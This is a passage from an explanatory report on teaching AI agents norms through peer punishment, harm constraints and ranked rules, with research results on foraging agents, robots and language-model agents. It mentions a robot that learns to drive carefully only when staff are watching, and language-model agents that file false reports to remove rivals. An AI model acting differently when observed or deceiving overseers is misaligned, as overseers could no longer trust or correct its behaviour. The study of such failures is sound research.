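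| | No taboo | Taboo on the poisonous berry | Added taboo on a harmless berry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent poisoned | Does not fall | Falls | Falls further |
| Forbidden berries eaten early in training | – | Fewer | More |
| Forbidden berries eaten later in training | – | More | Fewer |
| Hits on marked agents early in training | – | Fewer | More |
| Group return after initial learning | Lowest | Higher | Highest in mid-training |

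The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. The taboo also increased the group's reward, even counting the reward lost to punishments. Adding the pointless taboo doubled the number of forbidden berries, yet later in training these agents ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only the useful taboo.

The researchers divided training into ten equal periods and compared the returns of groups with one taboo and groups with two in each period. The groups with two taboos had significantly higher returns in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The difference in the sixth is no longer significant after a correction for ten comparisons.

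The advantage in points was therefore temporary, although the extra taboo kept reducing poisoning. In their 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Enforcing a useless rule may continue to hurt the group's score, or the agents may avoid poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly. They think such drawbacks weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

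### Why a pointless rule helped

The agents soon stopped firing at unmarked neighbours, because those shots only lost them points. Then they became better at hitting marked ones. As punishment became more reliable, they ate fewer forbidden berries, and the number of punishments fell because there were fewer offenders.

Köster and colleagues argue that the extra taboo helped because enforcement is a general skill. Chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate, whereas compliance requires learning to recognise each forbidden berry. If all 24 kinds are equally common, an untrained agent that eats 100 berries commits about four offences under one taboo and about eight under two. Its neighbours then get twice as much practice at punishing, and as they improve, the agent learns to avoid the poison more quickly.

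Differences between populations fit this explanation. With one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39, weak enough to be chance in a sample of 15. The agents in a population all react to one another, so even the stronger correlation doesn't show what caused what.

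The rule was also a small burden, since it ruled out one harmless kind of berry among 23 in a world with plenty of food. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), an earlier study of silly rules, found that simulated groups with many such rules were less likely to collapse after a false scare about how few members were willing to punish, provided the rules were a small enough burden. The silly rules helped in those simulations because frequent enforcement of minor rules helps members judge whether others will enforce the important ones.

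### Agents tested alone

To find out what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues copied them at 20 points in training and put each copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. They measured how many steps the copy took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent, up to a limit of 30. The copies did not learn during these tests.

Agents trained with one or two taboos avoided the poisonous berry, while agents trained without taboos did not. Agents trained with the second taboo, which forbade a harmless berry, avoided that berry too. They also avoided the poisonous berry more strongly than agents trained with one taboo, and were quicker to punish a marked agent. Early readiness to punish was again correlated with later avoidance of poison (−0.86 with one taboo and −0.46 with two), though the second correlation could be due to chance.

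These tests rule out the possibility that agents avoided the berry only because they were busy chasing or fleeing others. They don't show that a pointless rule is the best way to provide the practice, because a designer might get the same benefit by placing marked dummy agents in the training world instead of banning a harmless berry.

### What the designers supplied

Köster and colleagues chose the taboos and marked every offender without error. They acknowledge that they also gave agents a "hefty reward" for punishing offenders, and that they did not show punishment would arise without it. Without that reward, an agent loses 20 points every time it fires, and agents in the world without taboos gave up firing soonest.

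A designer with a perfect detector could also skip the punishers and subtract 35 points as soon as an agent eats the berry. Nobody would have to take aim first, so the penalty would not be delayed and therefore discounted. Punishment by others is more useful when the designer lacks such a detector, for example when a delivery robot has to learn a ward's customs from its staff.

The group itself could supply the incentive to punish. One proposal is a metanorm, a rule for how to respond to violations. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) describes a version in which agents punish those who fail to punish offenders. Köster and colleagues expect their agents would also learn to do this if agents were marked for failing to punish, but they did not test it.

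Compliance may also depend on being watched. In the berry world, an offender carries its mark until another agent hits it, so eating the berry unseen only postpones the punishment. The agents therefore had no reason to learn to wait until nobody was looking, and they avoided the berry even when alone in the test room. A delivery robot that scrapes a door in an empty corridor carries no such mark, so if staff correct it only when they see the damage happen, it may learn to drive carefully only in front of them.

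Punishers also respond to an audience. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), punishment rates among people simulated with language models fell by 16% when nobody else would learn of the decision. They still punished often in private, so reputation explained only part of their behaviour.

### Norms that no designer chose

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents work out for themselves what to punish. All the agents see a shared record of who fired at whom. From this record, each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would punish another agent, given what that agent looks like. Its reward then includes an extra term:

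- +α for hitting an agent that the classifier expects the group to punish
- −β for hitting any other agent
- 0 for not hitting anybody

In most of the experiments, β was twice α. The designers still reward enforcement, but they do so by rewarding agents for agreeing with the group, without specifying what the norm should be.

In one of the games, berries of a colour grow faster the more common that colour is, so the agents do best if they all plant the same one. Half of them earn double from red berries and half from green, and nobody earns extra from blue. Over 20 runs, agents with the classifier settled on a single colour more often than ordinary agents and earned more, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They fired about as often as ordinary agents, so the improvement came from choosing different targets.

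Some groups settled on blue. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as acceptable, and the group then enforced a choice that none of its members preferred.

A harmful rule could spread in the same way. Köster and colleagues' agents earn 15 points for punishing a marked agent, whichever berry caused the mark, so they would have the same reason to enforce a taboo on a nourishing berry. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines norms by patterns of approval and punishment, whether or not the norms do any good. It also conjectures that groups tend to keep their existing norms because each punishment sets a precedent for the next. If hurried hospital porters scold every robot that stops for a patient, a robot that learns from scolding will learn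 not to stop.

Useful norms can also fade. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers learn throughout training, the group's return rose early and then fell. One explanation they offer is that once punishment has suppressed an act, the classifier gets no new examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves, so the act returns. Lipton and colleagues studied agents that forget penalties in a similar way. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps, but a frozen classifier can't learn a later change in the norm.

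Sharing a record of punishments also helped. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary agents, but worse than those with the shared record.

### When language models do the punishing

Several newer experiments with language models as the agents give less reason to think that punishment by peers helps. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Letting players pay to punish one another supports cooperation among people in such games, but it did not increase cooperation among language models of any size tested. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who contributed more received more punishment.

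These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may choose their targets better. Unlike these players, the foraging agents could also see a mark on each offender, earned a reward for hitting the right target and had hundreds of millions of steps in which to learn.

Agents that gain nothing from punishing others may prefer to leave it to somebody else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a second-order dilemma, because everyone benefits from enforcement but only the enforcer bears the loss. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language models discussed what rules their group should have. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members punish one another at a loss to themselves. They proposed only penalties that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose.

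Letting agents gain from punishing others can also encourage badly behaved agents to do it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), language-model agents could report one another for breaking rules, and any report immediately removed the accused agent. Half the agents in each group were badly behaved, either because they were instructed to win at all costs or because they had been fine-tuned on unrelated bad material, such as wrong medical advice. In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbots, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

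The same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports when the group shared a fishing lake. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, since overfishing harms everyone at the lake, while a marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, guilty or not. In the berry world, plentiful food and a 20-point penalty for hitting an unmarked neighbour protected innocent agents.

Their best remedy scores each agent's past reliability and lowers the score more sharply with every repeated false report. In the comparison they highlight, it removed good agents half as often as the simple system did, and bad agents just as often. No design was best in every setting.

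Agents don't always need punishment to learn a norm. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred norms by observing experienced members of the group and maintained those norms as the membership changed. The paper distinguishes between punishment as evidence that a norm exists and punishment as a reason to comply, and an agent already willing to comply needs only the evidence.

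Even recent models have difficulty interpreting that evidence. *NormGym* (2026) places an agent in a community whose members enforce a hidden rule, and examines what the agent believes at the end. Of the rules inferred by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 43% were spurious and only a small fraction were even partly correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol inferred fewer rules, of which 34% were at least partly correct. Many of the spurious rules placed special restrictions on areas that had none. A delivery robot that followed such a rule might take a longer route without the benefit that silly rules had in the berry world, because nobody else would be enforcing the robot's rule.

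## Do limits on harm work better than penalties?

Whether a penalty comes from the designer or from other agents, an agent still does harm whenever it gains more than it loses. A constraint limits the amount of harm instead. The designer decides how much harm is acceptable on average, and training looks for the policy with the highest return that stays within that limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

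Here r is the reward and c is the cost, which counts harm at each step separately from the reward, such as 1 for every bump into a person. E is the average over many runs and d is the limit. Researchers call this setup a constrained Markov decision process.

A learning algorithm still needs a single number to maximise. One common solution is to turn the constraint back into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The agent trains on r − λc, where the weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the standard rule for updating it. After each round of training, the program measures the average cost C and sets

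λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

where η is the step size. The weight rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Suppose the hospital courier bumps into somebody 25 times per 1,000 trips if it has no penalty, and every 2 points of penalty prevent one of those bumps. The hospital accepts 5 bumps per 1,000 trips. With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 2.5, the updates are:

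| Round | Penalty per bump | Bumps per 1,000 trips | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | +50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 6.3 | +3.1 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 4.7 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 39.8 | 5.1 | +0.2 |

The weight settles at 40. A designer who knew this in advance could set a fixed penalty of 40 and get the same policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a model of the environment to calculate such a weight for the civility game, but a multiplier can be adjusted using only measurements of the harm.

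The multiplier also adapts when conditions change. If the ward gets busier and the courier would now bump into people 35 times per 1,000 trips without a penalty, a fixed penalty of 40 allows 15 bumps. If the courier is still training, the multiplier rises to 60 and brings the number back to 5.

### When a fixed penalty gives a different policy

Some methods penalise only the excess over the limit, C − d. They subtract ρ × φ(C − d) from the training objective, where ρ is a fixed weight and φ is zero as long as the agent keeps to the limit. In an appendix, Belouadah and colleagues explain that if φ is smooth, such as the square of the excess, the resulting policy generally matches the constrained policy exactly only when ρ is infinite. Certain functions with a sharp corner at the limit can produce an exact match with a finite ρ, under some further conditions.

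The courier shows why. In this example, preventing one more bump loses the courier more delivery reward the fewer bumps remain, and at 5 bumps per 1,000 trips it loses 40 points. The table gives the number of bumps at which the courier does best:

| Weight ρ | Penalty on the squared excess | Penalty on the plain excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 24.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 20.5 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 99 | 5.2 | 5 |

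The squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so it can't outweigh 40 points there, and the courier always stays slightly over. The plain excess has the same slope everywhere above the limit, so any weight of at least 40 is enough. Belouadah and colleagues warn that large weights can amplify the noise in the agent's estimates and make it too cautious.

A fixed penalty per injury can also fail because the best policy is a mixture. In the earlier example, the courier's three routes earned 10, 4 and 0 extra points and caused 10, 5 and 0 injuries per 1,000 trips. No penalty made the middle route the best. If the hospital limits injuries to 5 per 1,000 trips and requires the courier to use the same route every time, the courier takes the middle route.

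If the courier may vary its route, however, it does better to take the fastest route on half its trips and the slowest on the other half. This injures the same number of people but earns 5 more points than the slowest route instead of 4. With a penalty of 1,000 points per injury, the fastest and slowest routes score the same, and so does any mixture of them. With a slightly lower penalty the courier always takes the fastest route, and with a slightly higher one it always takes the slowest. The limit therefore produces a policy that a fixed penalty can't, though a hospital might not want its robot to drive dangerously on half its trips.

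### A moral limit in text adventures

The artificial conscience in the Jiminy Cricket games evaluated each command separately. Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, argue that this is short-sighted because a slightly immoral act can prevent worse ones later. Lying to a guard, for example, might save the player from having to kill him. Their agent has an extra network that estimates how much immorality will follow from each command, much as a Q-value estimates future reward. A multiplier weighs this estimate against the game's points.

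The network learned from the games' moral labels, which the researchers reduced to 0 for moral and 1 for immoral, so murder and rudeness counted equally. They trained each agent three times per game and published the results as graphs. In *Suspect*, the agent with the limit behaved better than an unconstrained one and scored the same. In *Zork I* and *The Witness*, it also behaved better, but the unconstrained agent could reach a higher score.

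Li and colleagues then compared the multiplier with a fixed ban that used the same labels. They tried 5 and 10 both as the strength of the ban and as the starting value of the multiplier. The choice affected the agent with the ban more, so they conclude that an adjustable weight is less sensitive to the designer's first guess.

The multiplier may hardly have changed, though. Its step size was 0.0001 and training lasted at most 15,000 steps. Even if the estimated immorality had been 1 above the limit throughout, the multiplier would have risen by only 1.5 from a starting value of 5 or 10. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, which could explain the difference in sensitivity. The paper doesn't state the limit, so readers can't check whether the agent kept to it.

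The researchers also let the program tune the step size during training. In *The Witness*, this reduced immorality with both starting values. In *Moonmist*, it helped with a starting value of 10 but not with 5.

### Reacting before the limit is broken

A multiplier changes only after the program has measured the harm. In the courier example, the multiplier was zero while the robot bumped into 25 people, then higher than necessary in the next round. If the step size were 5 instead of 2.5, the multiplier would swing above and below 40 without settling. A step size of 0.5 would avoid the swings, but the courier would need 11 updates to get within one bump of the limit.

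*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts the penalty before the agent reaches the limit. The effective weight at a distance m below the limit is 1 / (τm), up to a maximum of τ. With τ at 10, the weight is 0.1 at a distance of 1, rises to 1 at a distance of 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 10 at a distance of 0.01. The designer has to choose a high enough maximum. The courier needs a weight of 40, so with a maximum of 10 it would still bump into people 20 times per 1,000 trips.

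Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent for staying below the limit. Their method, IP3O, adds a fixed weight times the following amount to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Here x is the cost minus the limit:

- x, if x is zero or more
- α × (exp(x/α) − 1), if x is below zero

The second expression is negative, so it acts as a bonus for safety, capped at α. Without the cap, an agent might stay so far from danger that it never reaches its goal.

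The courier is a counterexample to Hazra and colleagues' claim that any fixed weight at or above the best multiplier leads to the same policy as the constraint. With a weight of 60 and α at 1, it ends up with about 4.6 bumps per 1,000 trips instead of 5, because just below the limit it gains almost 60 points for preventing a bump and loses only 40. Raising α to 10 lowers the rate to about 2.2. The method can therefore make an agent more cautious than the designer asked for.

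The researchers tested IP3O on simulated robots in three standard collections of tasks, each with a limit of 25. They report that it had the fewest violations overall in two collections and slightly more than the best method in the third, where they set α to only 0.1. In a separate test on two running robots, an α of 0.1 led to higher rewards but frequent violations, while raising α above 0.5 didn't make the robots much safer. The designer no longer has to update a multiplier, but still has to choose α and the fixed weight.

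### Twelve methods on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues kept the multiplier and added a temporary boost. While the agent is over the limit, their method, CSPO, uses the weight

λ + α × (C − d) / s²

where s measures how strongly a small change in the policy affects the cost. In CSPO, α sets the strength of the boost. If α is 0.3 and the agent is 6 over the limit, the boost is 0.45 when s is 2 and 7.2 when s is 0.5. The agent therefore gets a strong push where its cost is slow to respond and a gentle one where a strong push might overshoot. The boost disappears once the agent is back within the limit.

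The researchers compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks. In five, a robot had to move forward without going too fast, and in the other four it had to reach goals or buttons without entering unsafe areas. The cost limit was 25 per run. Training lasted 10 million steps, in 500 epochs of 20,000, and was repeated five times. This table compares CSPO with PPO-Lag, a standard multiplier method, on five of the tasks. Each cell gives the number for PPO-Lag first, then the number for CSPO.

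| Task | Final cost | Violations in training | Epochs to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 22.0 / 23.7 | 112 / 66 | 7.1 / 3.1 |
| PointButton | 24.1 / 24.4 | 83 / 104 | 5.1 / 3.7 |
| CarButton | 25.8 / 23.4 | 214 / 116 | 11.8 / 4.5 |
| Ant | 24.3 / 24.5 | 122 / 123 | 14.0 / 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 / 15.5 | 110 / 40 | 26.3 / 8.2 |

A violation here appears to mean an epoch in which the average cost was over 25. CSPO returned to the limit faster than PPO-Lag on all nine tasks, but it didn't always violate it less often. CSPO's final cost was within the limit on every task, while PPO-Lag's exceeded it on four, mostly by a small amount.

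CSPO scored 2,008 on HalfCheetah, while at least four other methods that kept to the limit scored between 2,102 and 2,871. The paper nevertheless describes CSPO as consistently achieving the best returns on the movement tasks.

In the same results, IPO, a method with a fixed penalty weight, used a weight of 10 on all nine tasks and finished over the limit on eight. EPO, which adjusts its penalty with a separate network, finished over the limit on only one, by just 0.2. This suggests that adjusting the weight helps when one method has to work on many tasks. It doesn't show that a limit beats a penalty tuned for each task, because IPO used the same weight throughout.

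### Robots that follow instructions

SafeVLA, a 2025 method, applies a multiplier to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It starts with a model that can already do the task, then trains it further with a limit on the expected safety cost. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested SafeVLA against their own method, so their figures come from a competitor. They counted a trip as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations.

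| Simulated task | Measure | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home robot, reach a place | Success | 45% | 59% | 68% |
| | Cost | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Home robot, fetch an object | Success | 15% | 34% | 49% |
| | Cost | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Small wheeled robot, cluttered room | Success | 30% | 34% | 54% |
| | Cost | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Robot arm, reach past an obstacle | Success | 10% | 34% | 45% |
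| | Cost | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

SafeVLA reduced the safety cost by 86% when the home robot only had to reach a place, but by about a third when it also had to fetch something. Two out of three fetching trips still failed or included a violation. The limit also worked less well in new conditions. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting in the cluttered room, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7, about the same as that of the robot without safety training under normal conditions.

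ShieldVLA reportedly lowered the cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. But across all five tasks in the reported results, including a simple car simulation, the average reduction is a little under half.

All these robots were simulated, and Tayal and Nambi list tests on physical robots as a next step. A robot trained with a multiplier has to learn from violations, as it does with a fixed penalty. *CSPO* reports recovery times in epochs of 20,000 steps, a long time for a physical robot to be over its limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot models on safety costs predicted by a video model, so training can account for harm before it happens.

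### Limits on the worst cases

A limit on average harm allows rare but severe harm. Suppose the hospital counts a bump as 1 and a broken hip as 5, and accepts a total of 5 per 1,000 trips. Over 1,000 trips, a robot that bumps into five people and a robot that breaks one patient's hip both stay within the limit.

The designer could instead limit the average harm on the worst 0.1% of trips. That average is 1 for the first robot and 5 for the second, so a limit of 2 would allow the first and rule out the second. But the program needs thousands of trips to estimate it.

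Tayal and Nambi judge a trip's safety by its worst moment. Each state has a safety margin that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it breaks a rule. If a robot passes people with margins of 2.0, 1.5, −0.1 and 1.8 metres, the average is 1.3, but the −0.1 is a collision. A network learns to estimate, for each action, the worst margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can afterwards. The robot trains only on its task reward when the estimated margin is safe, and only on getting back to safety when it is not.

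This separation is meant to keep the robot from becoming too cautious, which can happen when a multiplier penalises it everywhere. To test it, Tayal and Nambi kept the network but used its estimates in an ordinary multiplier penalty. In the cluttered room, success fell from 54% to 33% and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. They credit the separate training for ShieldVLA's advantage over SafeVLA, but 7.8 is still far below SafeVLA's cost of 14.6, so most of the reduction in harm seems to come from the new safety estimate and most of the gain in success from the separate training.

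ShieldVLA's estimate doesn't fully solve the problem of rare disasters either. It takes the worst moment over time, but it still averages over random outcomes. If an action has a 99% chance of leading to a margin of 1 and a 1% chance of leading to a margin of −1, the average is 0.98, and the robot treats the action as safe.

*VLSA* (2025) objects that methods like SafeVLA treat safety as a soft goal in training and don't enforce it once the robot is working. It proposes adding a layer that applies explicit safety constraints to the robot's actions while it operates, without further training. Such a layer can make a robot too cautious. In Tayal and Nambi's tests, VisionCBF, a different method of this kind, had the lowest cost (1.22) when the home robot had to reach a place, but only 24% of its trips succeeded, compared with 45% for the robot with no safety training.

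### Choosing the cost and the limit

Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. For the cluttered room, Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model score every camera image on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They set each answer's weight by hand, from 2 to 5.

Replacing these scores with a simple signal for collisions lowered the wheeled robot's cost from 6.9 to 2.8, but also lowered its success rate from 54% to 31%. The simple signal had the opposite effect on the home robot fetching objects, raising its cost from 5.5 to 7.1 and its success rate from 49% to 60%. The learning method was the same in both cases, so changing the definition of harm was enough to make one robot more cautious and the other less.

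Designers also have to choose the limit, and one that sounds strict can still allow a lot of harm. An agent has no reason to do less harm than the limit allows, so it will go up to the limit whenever harm brings even a little extra reward. On five of the nine tasks in *CSPO*, the trained agent's final cost was between 23.4 and 24.5, just under the limit of 25. A penalty, by contrast, discourages every harmful act that earns less reward than the penalty takes away, however little harm the agent has done so far.

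A limit of zero would remove the allowance, but sometimes no policy can meet it. The convergence analysis in *CSPO* assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit. If a courier can injure people even when parked, because they trip over it, the multiplier would rise after every round with an injury and never come down. The courier would eventually stop delivering medicine and still be over the limit.

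## Can rules be ranked above the task instead of weighed against it?

An agent under a limit on harm may still cause harm up to that limit in exchange for task reward. Ranking the rules above the task rules out this trade. The agent first finds the policies that break the most important rule least, then uses the second rule to choose among them, and so on down the list. It uses the task reward last, only to choose among policies that do equally well on every rule. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

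### Rules that fit badly into a sum

Suppose a household robot cooks and cleans for a family with a small child. Four kinds of rule are hard to express in the usual sum of task reward and penalties:

- Some duties hold only under certain conditions. The robot must not leave a hot pan unattended if the child is in the kitchen, but a flat penalty for unattended pans would also apply while the child is at school.
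- Some rules have exceptions. The robot must stay out of the bedrooms at night, unless the smoke alarm goes off.
- Some duties begin with a breach. The robot must put knives back in the drawer. If it doesn't, it must at least put them out of the child's reach.
- Some rules always take precedence. Keeping boiling water away from the child comes before serving dinner on time, however late dinner is.

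A designer can write separate penalty terms for the first three, but has to work out in advance how the rules combine. When the terms are added together, the fourth holds only if the penalty for breaking a rule exceeds anything the robot could gain by breaking it.

### A supervisor that reasons about duties

Logicians express such rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Emery Neufeld of TU Wien connected it to reinforcement learning through a program called the normative supervisor. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld used the supervisor to mark violations during training. At each step, it translates the agent's situation into logical facts and adds the norms, including definitions such as "the nursery counts as a bedroom". A theorem prover then works out whether the agent's action is forbidden, taking all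 exceptions into account. If it is, the agent receives −1 in a separate reward that records only violations.

The agent learns two Q-values for each action, one for violations and one for the task. To rank the rules above the task, it keeps only the actions with the best violation value, then picks the one with the best task value. The size of the violation penalty doesn't affect this choice, because doubling it doubles every violation value and leaves their order unchanged.

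Neufeld tested this on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food in a maze and loses if the ghost catches him. Eating a special pellet turns the ghost blue and lets him eat it for 200 extra points. The norms forbid this indirectly. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Neufeld also trained an agent on a weighted sum of the two values. It learned the same policy as the ranked agent, so the two share a row in the table.

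| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained on violations as well | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only, forbidden moves blocked | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on violations, forbidden moves blocked | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training removed five-sixths of the violations and barely lowered the score. In the last two rows, the supervisor also blocked forbidden moves during play. It nearly always found a permitted move, so most of the remaining violations probably came from errors in the learned values. Blocking alone made the agent play badly because it had never learned to plan around the rule. A household robot with the same problem would carry the laundry upstairs before finding out that it may not enter the bedroom. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the trained agents behaved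 exactly like the first agent again.

This version of the supervisor handled exceptions well, but not duties that apply after a rule is broken. If the robot leaves a knife out of the drawer, it gets the same −1 whether it puts the knife on a high shelf or on the floor. Counting violations distinguishes the two cases, because using the shelf breaks one rule and using the floor breaks two. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a form of Neufeld's method that counts them, so a violation value of −2 means two expected violations.

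### Rules with a memory

The supervisor judges each moment separately, while many household rules concern a stretch of time. A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, attaches a reward to a rule written in temporal logic, which can express "always", "eventually" and "until". Take the rule that the robot must wash the dishes between dinner and midnight. It breaks this rule if the following becomes true:

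eventually (dinner ends and (dishes unwashed until midnight))

A program turns the formula into a small state machine with two states, "nothing due" and "dishes due". The agent observes the machine's current state along with its own surroundings, so it can learn that doing nothing all evening leads to a penalty at midnight.

The original restraining bolts rewarded compliance, which causes problems with conditional duties. An agent complies with "if the child is in the kitchen, watch the pan" whenever the child is elsewhere, so it would earn reward for all that time and could gain by prolonging its chores. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives an example in which no compliance reward works. A merchant earns 50 points for each resource he collects and 100 for each one he sells, with a discount factor of 0.9. A rule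 forbids him to cut wood, and he earns r points for every step in which he obeys it.

- Cutting wood earns 50 points, and selling it six steps later earns another 100 × 0.9⁶ = 53.1. To make him leave the wood, r must be above 103.1.
- He can also linger among bandits for five steps longer than the trip to market would take, collecting r each time. To make him go to market, r must be below 60.0.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method and penalised violations. In the merchant's case, the penalty for cutting wood must exceed 103.1 but has no upper limit, because lingering no longer earns a reward. Their normative restraining bolts cover three of the four kinds of rule. The penalty for an unattended pan applies only while the child is in the kitchen, and a bonus of equal size cancels the bedroom penalty when the smoke alarm sounds. A knife within the child's reach incurs a penalty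 of its own. But the designer still had to find the penalties by trial and error, and those for rules that take precedence need to be chosen carefully.

### From ranks to weights

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, replaced the trial and error with a calculation. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent has several separate rewards. Each norm becomes an objective with its own Q-values, and the designer supplies only the order of importance. The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI 2025, a major AI conference (Robohub, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper*, 2025).

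The method extends the one Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used for the civility game. It again computes every policy that is best for some set of weights, but it then looks for the smallest weights that give the top-ranked policy the highest total.

For example, the household robot has to carry hot soup to the dining table. Its first rule is to stay away from the child, and its second is to keep off the white rug.

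| Route | Breaches of rule 1 | Breaches of rule 2 | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the corner of the rug | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Straight across the rug | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Past the child | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |

The corner ranks highest because it never breaks the first rule and breaks the second only once. Going straight across earns 6 more points than the corner but breaks the second rule one more time, so that rule needs a weight above 6. Passing the child earns 2 more points than the corner and avoids a breach of the second rule, worth another 6, but adds 0.2 breaches of the first. The first rule therefore needs a weight above 8 / 0.2 = 40. The robot then trains on an ordinary weighted sum, with penalties just above 40 for the first rule and just above 6 for the second.

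Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest total under these weights obeys the ranking. If the norms never conflict, such a policy also minimizes violations of every norm. That minimum may be more than zero, and because the count is discounted, an agent can lower it just by delaying a violation.

Because each norm has its own Q-values, a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. The designer may need to recalculate the other weights, but doesn't have to repeat the slowest part of the computation. However, the Q-values are accurate only if the agent keeps following the policy it learned, so they may no longer identify the best action after a large change in the rules.

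The researchers demonstrated the method in three versions of the merchant's world:

- In the first, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The only way to market led through one such area. He crossed it, then avoided a second one even though the route through it offered more resources. With only the rule about danger, he circled near his home until time ran out.
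- In the second, he had to avoid danger and, if bandits attacked him there anyway, hand over his goods. He did so in the area he couldn't avoid and kept out of the next.
- In the third, he could not cut wood, but after 15 steps a permission to take one piece came into force. He passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and took no more.

A higher-ranked rule doesn't always need a heavier penalty. In the first test, the deadline ranked above the rule about danger, but its weight was 15.5 and the danger rule's was 57.5. Selling goods already gives the merchant a reason to reach the market, so the deadline needs a smaller penalty.

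These demonstrations use one small map, and finding two weights for the first took about two and a half hours. The number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, which makes the calculation infeasible for a real kitchen.

### Where strict ranking fails

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, question strict ranking. Under a strict ranking, even a tiny extra risk of breaking the first rule outweighs any benefit under the lower ones. A self-driving car whose first rule is to avoid collisions would never leave a garage where it can't collide with anything. The household robot would stop cooking, because boiling water always carries some risk. Strict ranking does still distinguish small risks from large ones, unlike the infinite penalty discussed earlier.

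The lower rules may also have no influence, because they matter only when two policies tie on everything above them, and exact ties are rare in a world with any randomness. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, add that when an agent has dozens of objectives, every action may do badly on at least one, so that doing nothing usually ranks highest.

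Learned values make this worse, because small errors break ties that should exist. Suppose two routes to the dining table are equally safe, but the robot's estimates of future violations differ slightly:

| Route | Estimated violation value | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | −0.0003 | 10 |
| Through the garden | −0.0001 | 2 |
| Past the child | −0.2 | 14 |

A strictly ranked robot carries the soup through the garden because of a difference of 0.0002, which is only noise.

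### Thresholds and softened ranks

A threshold treats all sufficiently good values as equal. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the ranking method from the 2022 Pac-Man test, replaces each violation value Q with

min(Q, C)

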